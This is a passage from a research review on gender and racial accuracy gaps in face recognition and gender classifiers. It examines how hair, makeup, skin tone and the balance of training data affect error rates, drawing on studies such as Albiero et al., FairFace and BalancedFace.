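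The cropped-face test therefore shows that hair isn't the only cause of the gap. Watson may still have used hair, as the hair-length table suggests. When hair length was matched, much of IBM's gap remained, but skin tone had no consistent effect in the synthetic faces. These two results would fit together if the rest of IBM's gap came from makeup, face shape or finer differences in hairstyle, because the synthetic faces in each family shared most of these.

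### Skin tone in later tests

Later evidence suggests that skin tone does affect commercial classifiers. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) reports a test on 30,000 celebrity photographs, which researchers re-created with a generator and then lightened or darkened. The table shows the percentage of women and men each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | Women, lightened | Women, unchanged | Women, darkened | Men, lightened | Men, unchanged | Men, darkened |
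|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Clarifai | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| FairFace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 7.1 | 3.4 |

All four classifiers were more likely to classify faces as female when the skin was lighter and as male when it was darker. Face++ showed the same pattern in 2017, when it mislabelled a third of darker women and almost no darker men. The effect on women is only one or two percentage points, far too small to explain error rates of 20% or 30%. However, most women in celebrity photographs are easy to classify, so a small shift towards "male" rarely changes their label. The same shift could matter more for a woman with short hair and no makeup, whose score is already close to the threshold. Nobody tested that combination. The generator may also have altered more than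 skin, since it sometimes changed the background or the direction of the person's gaze.

Repeated photographs of the same woman provide different evidence. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021), Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 930 of 24,857 mugshots of African American women, but it mislabelled only 30 of the 5,929 women in every picture. With about four pictures per woman, most of the errors must have been on women whom the software classified correctly at least once. A woman's skin tone changes little between arrests, while her hair and makeup can change a lot. The lighting can also change, which affects how dark her skin looks. Qiu and colleagues mention unusual hair length and exposure as possible reasons for the errors shared by Microsoft's, Amazon's and a research classifier, but they measured neither.

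### Hair and visible skin in face matching

Hair affects face matching differently, by covering part of the face. For *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame used a program to mark which pixels showed the face in cropped pictures from MORPH, a large collection of mugshots. The face filled 25% to 45% of the crop for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces, and their faces were smaller on average.

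The researchers then paired each woman's picture with a man's picture in which nearly the same area of the face was visible. In this set, women's false non-match rate was as low as men's or slightly lower, for both African American and White people. One of the matching networks had been trained on far more men than women and was not retrained. Women's higher false non-match rate in these mugshots therefore seems to come mainly from what the pictures show. Giving women and men the same mix of pictures with and without makeup improved the results for White women further. For Asian celebrities, equalising the visible face and makeup narrowed the gap but did not close it.

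Women still had more false matches. Albiero and colleagues suggested that this was because women's faces are more alike, but the group soon found that beards contribute by making men look different from one another. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) removed pictures of bald or bearded people and paired women with men whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture.

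Before this, African American women's scores for pairs of different people averaged 0.51 standard deviations above men's, and afterwards 0.13. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lets through 3 in 100,000 pairs of different men, the change would cut women's false match rate from nearly eight times men's to less than twice theirs. Among White people, the difference fell by only 24% with one network and by 61% with another. The test kept only a small part of the collection, partly because the beard detector wrongly flagged 68 of 100 clean-shaven African American men. The test also did not make the software safer for women, since men outside the test still have beards.

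Evidence that skin tone causes false matches is weaker. The 2023 review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments on mugshots of African American men. The pairs that networks came closest to confusing had about the same mix of skin tones as ordinary pairs, but they should have included more of the darkest men if dark skin caused false matches. Giving women and men similar face widths, heights or proportions did not close the gender gap.

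However, accuracy can differ by race even when faces are carefully matched. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the synthetic-face method to pairs of faces and varied pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way for every group. Three research networks were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones. The experiment changed the whole appearance of each face, including its features, so it does not isolate the effect of skin tone.

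### Which attributes to balance

These findings call into question the usual idea of a balanced test set, which is one with equal numbers of people and pictures from each group. Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that equal numbers do little to make a test of one-to-one matching fair. They drew samples of different sizes from each group and found that the scores barely changed. Differences in pose, brightness, image quality and how much of the face is visible matter more, because they change how hard each picture is to match.

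Researchers assembled a test set of 177,227 web photographs with limits on pose, brightness and quality. Compared with a random sample from the same source, these limits reduced the ratio of Asian women's false match rate to White men's from 27 to 16. The ratio for Black women barely changed, from 31 to 30.

The mugshot results on hair only partly held for these photographs. Equalising the visible face reduced the gender gap in scores for two pictures of the same person by about a quarter on average, but had almost no effect for Indian people. For pictures of different people, it narrowed the gap among Black people and widened it among Indian and White people. When Wu and Bowyer also removed bearded men, several gaps grew. Hairstyle affects matching, but the claim that it explains nearly all of the gender gap is based on mugshots. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*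 (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) also linked lower matching accuracy for people who use "she/her" pronouns to their more variable hairstyles, in a newer and more varied collection of photographs.

### What the training data may lack

The experiments suggest that training data for gender classification may include too few women with short hair and no makeup, whatever their skin tone. This is a more specific shortage than too few dark-skinned women.

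Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and perhaps more old people. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend variety in profession, cultural norms and income as well as ethnicity. Neither team trained a classifier on such data to see whether the gap closed. Adding ordinary photographs of African women could also work, even if skin tone matters little, because many of the new pictures would show short hair and faces without makeup. This may partly explain why the companies' 2018 updates helped.

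The closest test of such a remedy, in face matching, had discouraging results. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, trained networks on 5,000 men for whom they had both clean-shaven and bearded pictures. They varied the share of bearded pictures from none to all, but kept the men, the number of pictures and the 60,000 pictures of women the same. Networks trained on pictures of every man both with and without a beard did better overall. But even with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy depended on whether the men in the test pictures had beards, and much larger training sets widened the differences.

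A gender classifier may be easier to fix than a face-matching system. A beard hides part of the face that a matching system needs to compare, and more training pictures cannot recover it. Short hair leaves the face visible, so a classifier trained on enough pictures of short-haired women could in principle learn to give hair less weight.

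## Face matching trained with different shares of women

If a shortage of women in the training data causes the gender gap, training on more women should narrow it. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial product to test this, so Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 matching networks on different mixes of women and men. They belong to the Notre Dame group that later studied hair and beards.

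### Seven mixes and three loss functions

The researchers started with two public sets of web photographs. VGGFace2 has about 3.1 million usable pictures of 8,631 people, 40% of them women. MS1MV2 has 5.8 million pictures of 85,742 people, roughly a quarter of them women.

They made seven training sets from each dataset. One was the full set, and another kept every woman and an equal number of men. In the other five, women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the people. These five were the same size (22,499 people and about 1.9 million pictures for those from MS1MV2), so a set with more women did not have more data.

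They trained a network of the same design on each set with three loss functions. Softmax loss treats every person in the training set as a category, and it falls as the network gives more probability to the right one. The combined margin loss makes this task harder. Normally the network scores a picture against each person by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the picture's list of numbers and a reference list for that person. For the correct person, the training program replaces this score with a lower one:

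cos(θ + 0.3) − 0.2

To reach a low loss, the network must then place a picture much closer to the right person than to anyone else. Triplet loss uses three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and moves the first two together and the third away. There are 42 networks, one for each combination of two sources, seven mixes and three losses.

The researchers tested the networks on the MORPH mugshots, which they split into White and African American people; high-quality portraits taken at Notre Dame; and IJB-B, a set of celebrity pictures of very uneven quality. They measured accuracy as the percentage of same-person pairs that a network recognises when the match threshold lets through 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people. They seem to have set this threshold separately for women and men, since one network recognised 71% of women's pairs and 0.4% of men's on the same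 test. The figures therefore do not show the effect of a shared threshold.

### Diminishing returns from more women

The combined margin loss with MS1MV2 gave the most accurate networks. The table shows their accuracy on White mugshots, in per cent.

| Women in training | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.94 | 99.50 | 4.56 |
| 25% | 96.51 | 99.21 | 2.70 |
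| 50% | 97.45 | 99.24 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 97.57 | 98.59 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 97.71 | 90.91 | −6.80 |

Raising the share of women in the training data from zero to half cut the rate of missed pairs among women from 5.1% to 2.6%. Replacing the remaining men with women, which doubled the number of women, only cut it to 2.3%. Even with equal numbers of women and men in training, the network missed pairs among women more than three times as often as among men.

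The network did strikingly well on women even when it was trained on none. On African American mugshots, its accuracy on women was 97.88% after training without any women and 98.35% after training only on women. Much of what it learns from men's faces evidently carries over to women's. Learning may carry over less well between ethnic groups. When *Frequency Matters* (2025) left one ethnic group at a time out of training, accuracy on that group fell sharply.

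Adding men's pictures even improved the results for women. Three of the MS1MV2 training sets contain the same 22,499 women. Accuracy on White women was 97.71% with these women alone, 99.09% when the set also had an equal number of men, and 99.39% with the full set, in which about a quarter of the people were women. The researchers trained on the two larger sets for twice as long, which may account for some of the gain. But a developer who balanced this dataset by deleting men would have made the product slightly worse for women.

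### Which mix gave the smallest gap

According to the paper's abstract, the gender gap was smallest when the training set had more men than women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, the 2023 review that the same group helped write, instead reports that the gap was smallest with the sets that were 75% women.

The tables support the review. They compare the five equal-sized mixes 24 times, once for each combination of loss, source and group of test pictures. One comparison is meaningless because the networks failed almost completely. In the other 23, the gap was smallest with 75% or 100% women in 18, with equal numbers in four and with 75% men in one. For the most accurate loss and source, 75% women gave the smallest gap on all four groups of test pictures, which matches the paper's conclusion. The statement in the abstract is probably a slip, perhaps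 from confusing the smallest gap with the highest average accuracy, which these networks reached with equal numbers on two groups and with 75% men on the other two.

A smaller gap between the sexes did not always mean better results for women. On White mugshots, raising the share of women in the training data from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap by 0.77 percentage points, but 0.65 of that came from lower accuracy on men. On the celebrity pictures, the gap fell from 24.6 points to 14.0, but accuracy fell for both sexes. Accuracy did rise for African American women, from 98.44% to 98.85%.

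Training on one sex also had different effects on women and men. Results for men were best after training on men alone in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but results for women were best after training on women alone in only five (the paper reports six). Klare and colleagues had found something similar in 2012 with a much simpler algorithm.

### Large gains under one loss, none under another

The researchers also compared each full set with its balanced version. The table gives the accuracy on African American women, in per cent.

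| Loss | VGGFace2, full → balanced | MS1MV2, full → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.08 → 84.77 | 83.19 → 84.28 |
| Triplet | 59.27 → 63.01 | 84.17 → 85.28 |
| Combined margin | 86.68 → 82.76 | 99.70 → 99.59 |

Balancing the data appeared to nearly solve the problem with softmax on VGGFace2, but with the combined margin loss it either left these women's results unchanged or made them worse.

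The large softmax gain is also odd. Balancing raised women's share of the people in the training set only from 40% to 50%. Accuracy on African American men also rose, from 91.38% to 94.60%, even though the balanced set had a third fewer men. Giving women more weight does not explain an improvement for men. That training run may have gone better than the other by chance, and with only one network trained per combination, there is no way to tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

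Albiero and colleagues conclude that balancing tends to help women when the loss function or the dataset is weaker, but that with the best loss function and dataset, training on the full set, which has more pictures of men, usually gives higher accuracy for both sexes. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of balance from that of size, because the balanced version of MS1MV2 has about 1.9 million fewer pictures of men. It still reflects the choice many developers face, because deleting pictures of men is much easier than finding more pictures of women.

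Mislabelled pictures may have reduced accuracy more than any change in the proportion of women and men. When trained on the full VGGFace2 with the combined margin loss, the network recognised only 0.01% of same-person pairs in the celebrity pictures. The researchers then trained it on a subset of MS1MV2 with the same numbers of women and men as VGGFace2 but only about a fifth as many pictures, and it recognised 41.87% of men's pairs and 20.58% of women's. They suspect that VGGFace2 has too many pictures labelled as the wrong person, and that this loss function is especially sensitive to such errors.

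### Software labels and other limits

MS1MV2 came without gender records, so the researchers ran a gender classifier on every picture and accepted a label for a person if the classifier gave it to at least 75% of that person's pictures. Such classifiers have often mislabelled women as men. If this one did, the "men only" set included some women, and leaving women out is more harmful than the results suggest.

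The researchers also used software to check whether race and age differed between the training sets. Racial makeup barely differed, and most people in every set were White. The sets with more women had somewhat more people aged 16 to 29 and fewer aged 50 to 69, though about half the people in every set were between 30 and 49. A small part of the effect of adding women could therefore come from adding younger people. The study also did not vary the number of Black women separately, so it cannot show whether a shortage of Black women in particular causes errors.

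These were academic networks, and a company with more data or another training method might get different results. A matching network also doesn't classify faces by gender, so these results don't show how balanced data would affect the gender classifiers in the 2018 audit.

### Why women's scores overlap more

In a companion paper, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, K.S. and colleagues (2020) examined the similarity scores behind these accuracy figures. Genuine scores compare two pictures of the same person, and impostor scores compare pictures of two different people. A matching system works well when the two sets of scores lie far apart. With a standard ArcFace network, women's genuine scores were lower than men's and their impostor scores were higher, so the two sets lay closer together for women. This held for African American, White and Asian people.

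D-prime measures the distance between genuine and impostor scores as the difference between their averages divided by their typical spread. It was 9.64 for men and 8.27 for women on White mugshots, and 10.32 for men and 8.70 for women on African American mugshots.

A small drop in the distance between the average genuine score and the average impostor score can cause many more errors. Suppose both genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that lets through 1 in 100,000 impostor pairs is then about 4.3 standard deviations above the impostor average. If the genuine average is 6 standard deviations above the impostor average, the system misses about 4% of genuine pairs. If it is 5.5 standard deviations above, the system misses about 11%.

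On the mugshots and the Notre Dame portraits, the threshold that gave men a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 gave women a rate about ten times as high, or roughly 1 in 10,000.

To test whether the training data was the cause, the researchers trained two new networks on sets with equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of pictures of each. Women's genuine and impostor scores were still closer together than men's on all the test sets, although the difference between women and men was smaller on the Notre Dame portraits.

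The group's later experiments suggest that women's genuine scores may stay low with balanced data because hair and makeup hide or change more of their faces. The high impostor scores are harder to explain. In one of those experiments, described in the 2023 review, the researchers took one picture of each person and repeatedly merged the most similar pictures into clusters. Women's pictures merged sooner than men's, which the researchers took as a sign that women's faces are more alike. But the similarity scores came from a network trained mostly on men, so the test cannot show whether women's faces are more alike or the network had not learned to tell them apart.

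*Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020), from the same group, concludes that women's lower accuracy is largely due to biology and hairstyles, "and not to face recognition methods and training datasets". That is too strong, because training data still affects which sex is matched more accurately, even though the content of the pictures limits what training can achieve. In the table for White mugshots, the network trained without men was nearly seven points more accurate on women than on men, while networks trained on every other mix were more accurate on men with the same pictures. In their 2021 study of hair and makeup, Albiero and colleagues also found that women's impostor scores were not higher than men's on one set of Asian celebrities when they used a network trained on balanced data.

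### Unequal racial mixes

Many later experiments cover ethnicity but not gender. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), for example, evaluates ethnic groups only. These experiments are still useful here because they test the same assumption, that training on equal numbers of people from each group produces equal accuracy.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on 89 mixes of African, Asian, White and Indian faces. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each. The networks had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four groups, which is zero when the network is equally accurate for all of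 them. The table shows four of the mixes, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training mix | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.52 | 70.15 | 72.05 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.60 |
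| 50% African, 50% White | 76.38 | 72.90 | 83.68 | 77.10 | 77.52 | 15.20 |

With equal numbers, accuracy was nine points higher on White faces than on African ones. Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the second mix, which reduced the variance by more than a third with almost no loss of average accuracy. Chance probably played a part in this result, because swapping about 80 of the mix's African people for Indian ones raised the variance to 12.16, and such a small change in the data is unlikely to have that much effect. The general pattern is more convincing, since sets with 40%, 60% and 100% African faces also had variances below 10.

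The last two mixes show that aiming only for equal results can lower accuracy. The mix of African and Asian faces gave the most equal results of all 89, but accuracy was lower for every group than with equal numbers. Half African and half White faces gave higher accuracy for every group, including Asian and Indian people, who were not in the training set, but this network was more biased by the researchers' measure.

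In another experiment, they added to a balanced set either more pictures of the people already in it or the same number of pictures of new people. More pictures of the same people nearly always helped more, an effect that can't be seen by counting the people in each group. The networks in both experiments were trained on only around 100,000 pictures, so the results may not hold for a system trained on millions.

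### Balancing scores instead of categories

Another objection is that a dataset with equal numbers of people in each category can still be unbalanced, because some people fit their category much better than others. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, trained a classifier to score each picture on how well it fit the African, Asian, White and Indian categories. In a training set with 7,000 people in each category, they found that the average score for a person's own category differed between the groups.

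They then removed people one at a time. At each step, their program removed the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average score. For comparison, they removed the same number of people at random, which kept the categories about equal. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a version of the method in which people with more pictures were more likely to stay. The last column is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

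| Training set | African | Asian | White | Indian | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 93.38 | 94.22 | 96.67 | 94.88 | 94.79 | 1.39 |
| 3,500 removed at random | 93.15 | 93.55 | 96.28 | 94.47 | 94.36 | 1.39 |
| 3,500 removed by score | 93.98 | 94.32 | 96.18 | 94.73 | 94.80 | 0.97 |

Removing people by score reduced the spread without lowering the average. Part of the advantage over random removal may come from the extra pictures it keeps, but a version that ignored the number of pictures also reduced the spread, to 1.13, with an average of 94.65%. Correcting doubtful ethnic labels first did not eliminate the benefit, so the method does more than remove labelling mistakes.

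Neto and colleagues claim that their approach consistently beats balancing by category, but their own tables include exceptions. A third version, which also took the number of people in each group into account, had a spread of 1.60 after removing 7,000 people, against 1.44 for random removal. The differences are also small, given that removing 1,000 people at random changed the spread from 1.39 to 1.27. The method tends to discard people whom the classifier finds hard to place, possibly including many of mixed ancestry. Neto and colleagues do not report accuracy on such people separately, and they did not balance scores for gender.

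Researchers can also generate a balanced set from scratch. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a matching network on about 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people, evenly spread across race, age and gender. Its accuracy differed less between groups than that of two networks trained on other synthetic faces, but its overall accuracy was lower. The three training sets came from different generators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. One measure of the difference between groups divides the worst-off group's rate of missed matches by the overall rate, so it would not change if the network missed twice as many people in every group. An earlier comparison, *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), generally found less gender bias in a network trained on real faces than in those trained on synthetic ones.

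## Gender classifiers trained on balanced face sets

The case for changing the training data is stronger in gender classification than in face matching, where training on equal numbers of women and men helped some networks and not others. A classifier trained on FairFace, a set of photographs roughly balanced by race, was more accurate on both women and men than classifiers trained on three older sets.

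### How FairFace was built

Kärkkäinen and Joo's paper *FairFace* (2019) introduced a dataset of the same name. They wanted ordinary people instead of celebrities or politicians, so they started from a large public collection of Flickr photographs. They labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate which groups each country's pictures contained, then used the estimates to decide how many pictures to take from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped using pictures from the United States and Europe. The finished set has 108,501 faces in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

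Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each face by race, gender and age group. Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label if at least two workers agreed. Otherwise they had three more workers label the face, and discarded it if those workers also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every face where the model's label differed from the workers'. This would catch random mistakes, but not consistent ones that the model had learned from the workers.

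The set is balanced mainly by race. According to *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), it is still uneven across combinations of race and age.

### FairFace against three older sets

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained four classifiers with the same network design, one each on FairFace, UTKFace (about 20,000 faces), LFWA+ (a version of *Labeled Faces in the Wild* with added labels) and CelebA (about 200,000 pictures of celebrities). They tested all four on about 21,000 faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests. The table gives the percentage of each group that each classifier labelled correctly.

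| Training set | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 91.7 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| UTKFace | 79.5 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| LFWA+ | 43.2 | 97.4 | 68.0 | 94.6 |
| CelebA | 91.9 | 81.9 | 95.8 | 82.9 |

The CelebA classifier did as well on Black women as the FairFace one, but it tended to label faces female and mislabelled nearly one in five Black men. Averaging a classifier's accuracy on women and on men is a rough way to check whether it is more accurate overall or just favours one label. By this measure, the FairFace classifier was the best at telling Black women from Black men, with an average of 93.8%, compared with 86.9% for CelebA, 85.2% for UTKFace and 70.3% for LFWA+.

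FairFace is much larger than UTKFace and LFWA+, so Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained classifiers on subsets of it. A classifier trained on 18,000 FairFace images labelled 93.0% of women and 94.6% of men correctly, compared with 84.3% and 93.1% for one trained on all of UTKFace. The number of images therefore does not explain the difference.

It is less clear that racial balance improves accuracy. A classifier trained on only 9,000 FairFace images correctly classified the gender of 92.9% of White faces, against 91.0% for one trained on UTKFace. If the 9,000 images had the same racial mix as the full FairFace set, about 1,700 of them showed White faces. UTKFace has several thousand, so a shortage of White faces can't explain its lower accuracy on them. FairFace's pictures may have been more varied, better labelled or more like the test pictures. Mechanical Turk workers labelled both FairFace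 and the test faces, which would help a classifier that had learned such workers' labelling habits.

The FairFace classifier was still less accurate on women than on men, by an average of 0.9 percentage points over the three tests. That average is small partly because opposite gaps cancel out. The classifier was 1.3 points more accurate on women than on men in the tweets, but 2.3 points less accurate in the news photographs. It was also four points less accurate on Black women than on Black men.

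Kärkkäinen and Joo suggest that unbalanced training data probably caused the gaps in the commercial products too. Their experiment shows that poorly chosen data can produce gaps at least that large, but they did not have the companies' data either.

### BalancedFace

Six years later, in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tried to balance age, race and gender together. They built a dataset called BalancedFace by combining FairFace and UTKFace with pictures from other collections and evening out the numbers across 189 combinations of the three attributes. Two genders would give an even number of combinations, so the count probably includes a third gender category, "other", for which the team had no pictures. That would leave 126 combinations with pictures.

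The team trained three identical classifiers, one on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of faces labelled correctly for six of the ten race and gender groups they reported.

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Black men | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| White men | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| East Asian women | 88.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
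| East Asian men | 70.1 | 68.2 | 74.1 |

Training the gender classifier on BalancedFace instead of UTKFace raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points for Black women but lowered it by 19 for Black men. Average accuracy for Black faces went from 73.8% to 72.8%, so the classifier became no better at telling Black women from Black men. With UTKFace, it misclassified too many Black women as male; with BalancedFace, its errors were spread evenly between Black women and Black men. Accuracy also fell by 4.5 points for White women and 7.2 points for East Asian women.

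Training on BalancedFace instead of UTKFace lowered average accuracy across all ten groups from 78.5% to 76.1%, but it narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 37.5 points to 9.5. BalancedFace is still preferable if the worst-served group matters most, because the lowest group accuracy rose from 55.0% to 71.5%. Compared with FairFace, BalancedFace gave a ten-group average 1.1 points higher and a gap half as large.

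Balancing the training images by age did little to improve accuracy for older women. The classifier correctly labelled 68.0% of women aged 60 to 69 after training on UTKFace, 57.9% with FairFace and 63.2% with BalancedFace. Bahiru and colleagues highlight BalancedFace's improvement over FairFace, but accuracy was highest with UTKFace. With BalancedFace, the classifier was still 22 percentage points more accurate for men of that age.

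All these accuracies are low for this task, as other networks trained on FairFace exceed 90%. The team used MobileNetV2, a small network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained only a small final part of it to classify gender. With so little to adjust, the network may have been able to improve on some groups only by getting worse on others, a trade-off that a larger network would not face. The losses among Black men and White women could therefore be a product of the set-up.

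The tests may not be comparable either. Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into training and test images and name no common test set. If they tested each classifier on images from its own dataset, the 55.0% and the 72.1% are for different women. Their tables contain evidence for and against this. Two of the classifiers have no results for infants or people over 70, which suggests their test images included none. But the UTKFace classifier has separate results for East and Southeast Asians, whom UTKFace does not distinguish. The paper also describes two training methods, a plain one and one that penalises differences between groups, and it is not clear which produced the figures.

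### Five networks trained on the same faces

If the data determined the gaps, different networks trained on the same data should have similar gaps. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) tested this in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* by training five networks on FairFace and running them on 10,954 other FairFace images. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly.

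| Network | All women | All men | Black women | Middle Eastern women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.1 | 94.1 | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| VGGFace | 90.8 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 96.0 |
| VGG-19 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 84.4 | 96.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 55.9 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 60.1 |

Two of the five networks were more accurate on women and three on men, but all five were least accurate on Black women. Inception-v4's accuracy was so low that its training had probably gone wrong.

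FairFace's training set has 6,137 images of Black women and 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet every network was at least 11 percentage points more accurate on Middle Eastern women. The lower accuracy on Black women was therefore not due to the set having fewer images of them than of other women.

Krishnan and colleagues suggest that women's and men's faces are more similar in shape among Black people than among people of other races. They marked 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and had a program sort Black faces into two clusters by the positions of these points. The clusters did not separate women from men well. However, the team did not report the same test for any other race, so the result does not show that Black faces are unusual in this respect.

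The team also trained networks on 10,143 UTKFace images, 59% of which showed men, and tested them on the same FairFace images. VGG-16's accuracy on women was 92.3% after training on FairFace but 62.2% after training on UTKFace, and its accuracy on Black women fell from 83.8% to 53.0%. Skewed data may not explain the whole drop, because the FairFace training set was more than eight times as large and came from the same collection as the test images. Inception-v4 was more accurate on women after training on UTKFace.

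### Rebalancing without labels

Labelling a new dataset by gender is expensive. *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) instead used a biased classifier to label the FairFace images and kept the labels with the highest confidence. The classifier, which was free, had correctly labelled 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women in 2,504 test pictures, mostly of East Asian people.

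Ordinary retraining on these labels would repeat the bias, because the classifier labels too many faces "male" with high confidence. The team's method, pseudo-balancing, draws equal numbers of faces labelled "female" and "male", retrains the classifier on them and repeats the process. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of other ways of using FairFace.

| Further training | Men | Women | Average |
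|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 48.6 | 73.3 |
| FairFace, classifier's own labels | 97.4 | 54.1 | 75.7 |
| FairFace, own labels, pseudo-balanced | 82.4 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| FairFace, true labels | 95.4 | 79.7 | 87.5 |
| FairFace, then a mix with pictures from the test collection, true labels | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

Pseudo-balancing nearly closed the gap between women and men and raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, although accuracy for men fell by 15.5 points. Simply lowering the original classifier's threshold for "female" might have worked as well, with no retraining. If its scores for women and for men follow bell curves of equal width, this would have given about 84% accuracy for both. Dong and colleagues did not report this comparison.

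Pseudo-balancing can also reduce accuracy. When the new images showed only East Asian women, it lowered accuracy on women from 74.6% to 44.1%. Every "male" label in such a set is wrong, so selecting equal numbers of images labeled "male" and "female" makes half the new labels wrong.

The last row is strong evidence for the value of suitable data. Training on pictures from the same collection as the test pictures raised accuracy for women from 79.7% to 96.2%, and accuracy for men rose slightly too. FairFace's training images already included more than 12,000 East Asian faces, so the group was not missing before. The added pictures presumably also matched the test pictures in other ways, such as age and photographic style.

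### Training with captions

Anoop Krishnan, who had led the comparison of five networks, trained a gender classifier on both pictures and captions in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (2025). The pictures came from CelebA, and another model, BLIP, wrote a caption for each one. At test time the classifier received only the picture, and a small added network estimated what a caption would have contributed.

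On FairFace images, captions raised accuracy on Black women from 64.2% to 77.0% and lowered it on Black men from 89.5% to 85.0%. The average for Black faces rose from 76.8% to 81.0%, whereas it did not improve with BalancedFace. Overall accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.7%, and the standard deviation across 14 race-and-gender groups fell from 7.8 to 4.2 points.

These gains required no new faces in the classifier's own training set and no race labels. But BLIP had been trained on a large collection of images and text, so its captions added information from outside CelebA. Captions built from CelebA's own labels helped much less, with an overall accuracy of 84.5%. A comparison method based on CLIP, another image-and-text model, reached 80.1% on Black women, higher than Krishnan's method.

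### General image-and-text models as classifiers

Models like CLIP can classify gender without being trained for the task. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures and represents pictures and text as lists of numbers. A user can compare a picture's numbers with those for the phrases "a face photograph of a man" and "a face photograph of a woman" and choose the closer phrase. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) used this method on 11,299 pictures from Adience.

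The best version of CLIP labelled 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women correctly. After the team moved the threshold, the figures were 95.6% and 96.1%. The effect was much larger on pictures cropped to the eyes:

| Eye region only | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original threshold | 98.8 | 54.9 |
| CLIP, adjusted threshold | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| Classifier trained on CLIP's numbers | 85.1 | 87.1 |

A 44-point gap disappeared without any change to the model or its training data, and training a classifier added little. Most people in Adience are lighter-skinned, so the test provides little evidence about darker-skinned women, for whom the best threshold may be different.

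Newer models that answer questions about pictures also have accuracy gaps between men and women, but not always in the same direction. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked nine open models for the gender of nearly 2,000 people from FairFace, with equal numbers from each combination of race and gender. On tightly cropped faces, five models did better on men and four on women. MMaDA had the widest gap, labelling 91.9% of men and 68.5% of women correctly. With a looser crop of the same pictures, it scored about 94% for both, and no model's gap exceeded six points. The models may have been missing the extra hair and clothing that a looser crop shows.

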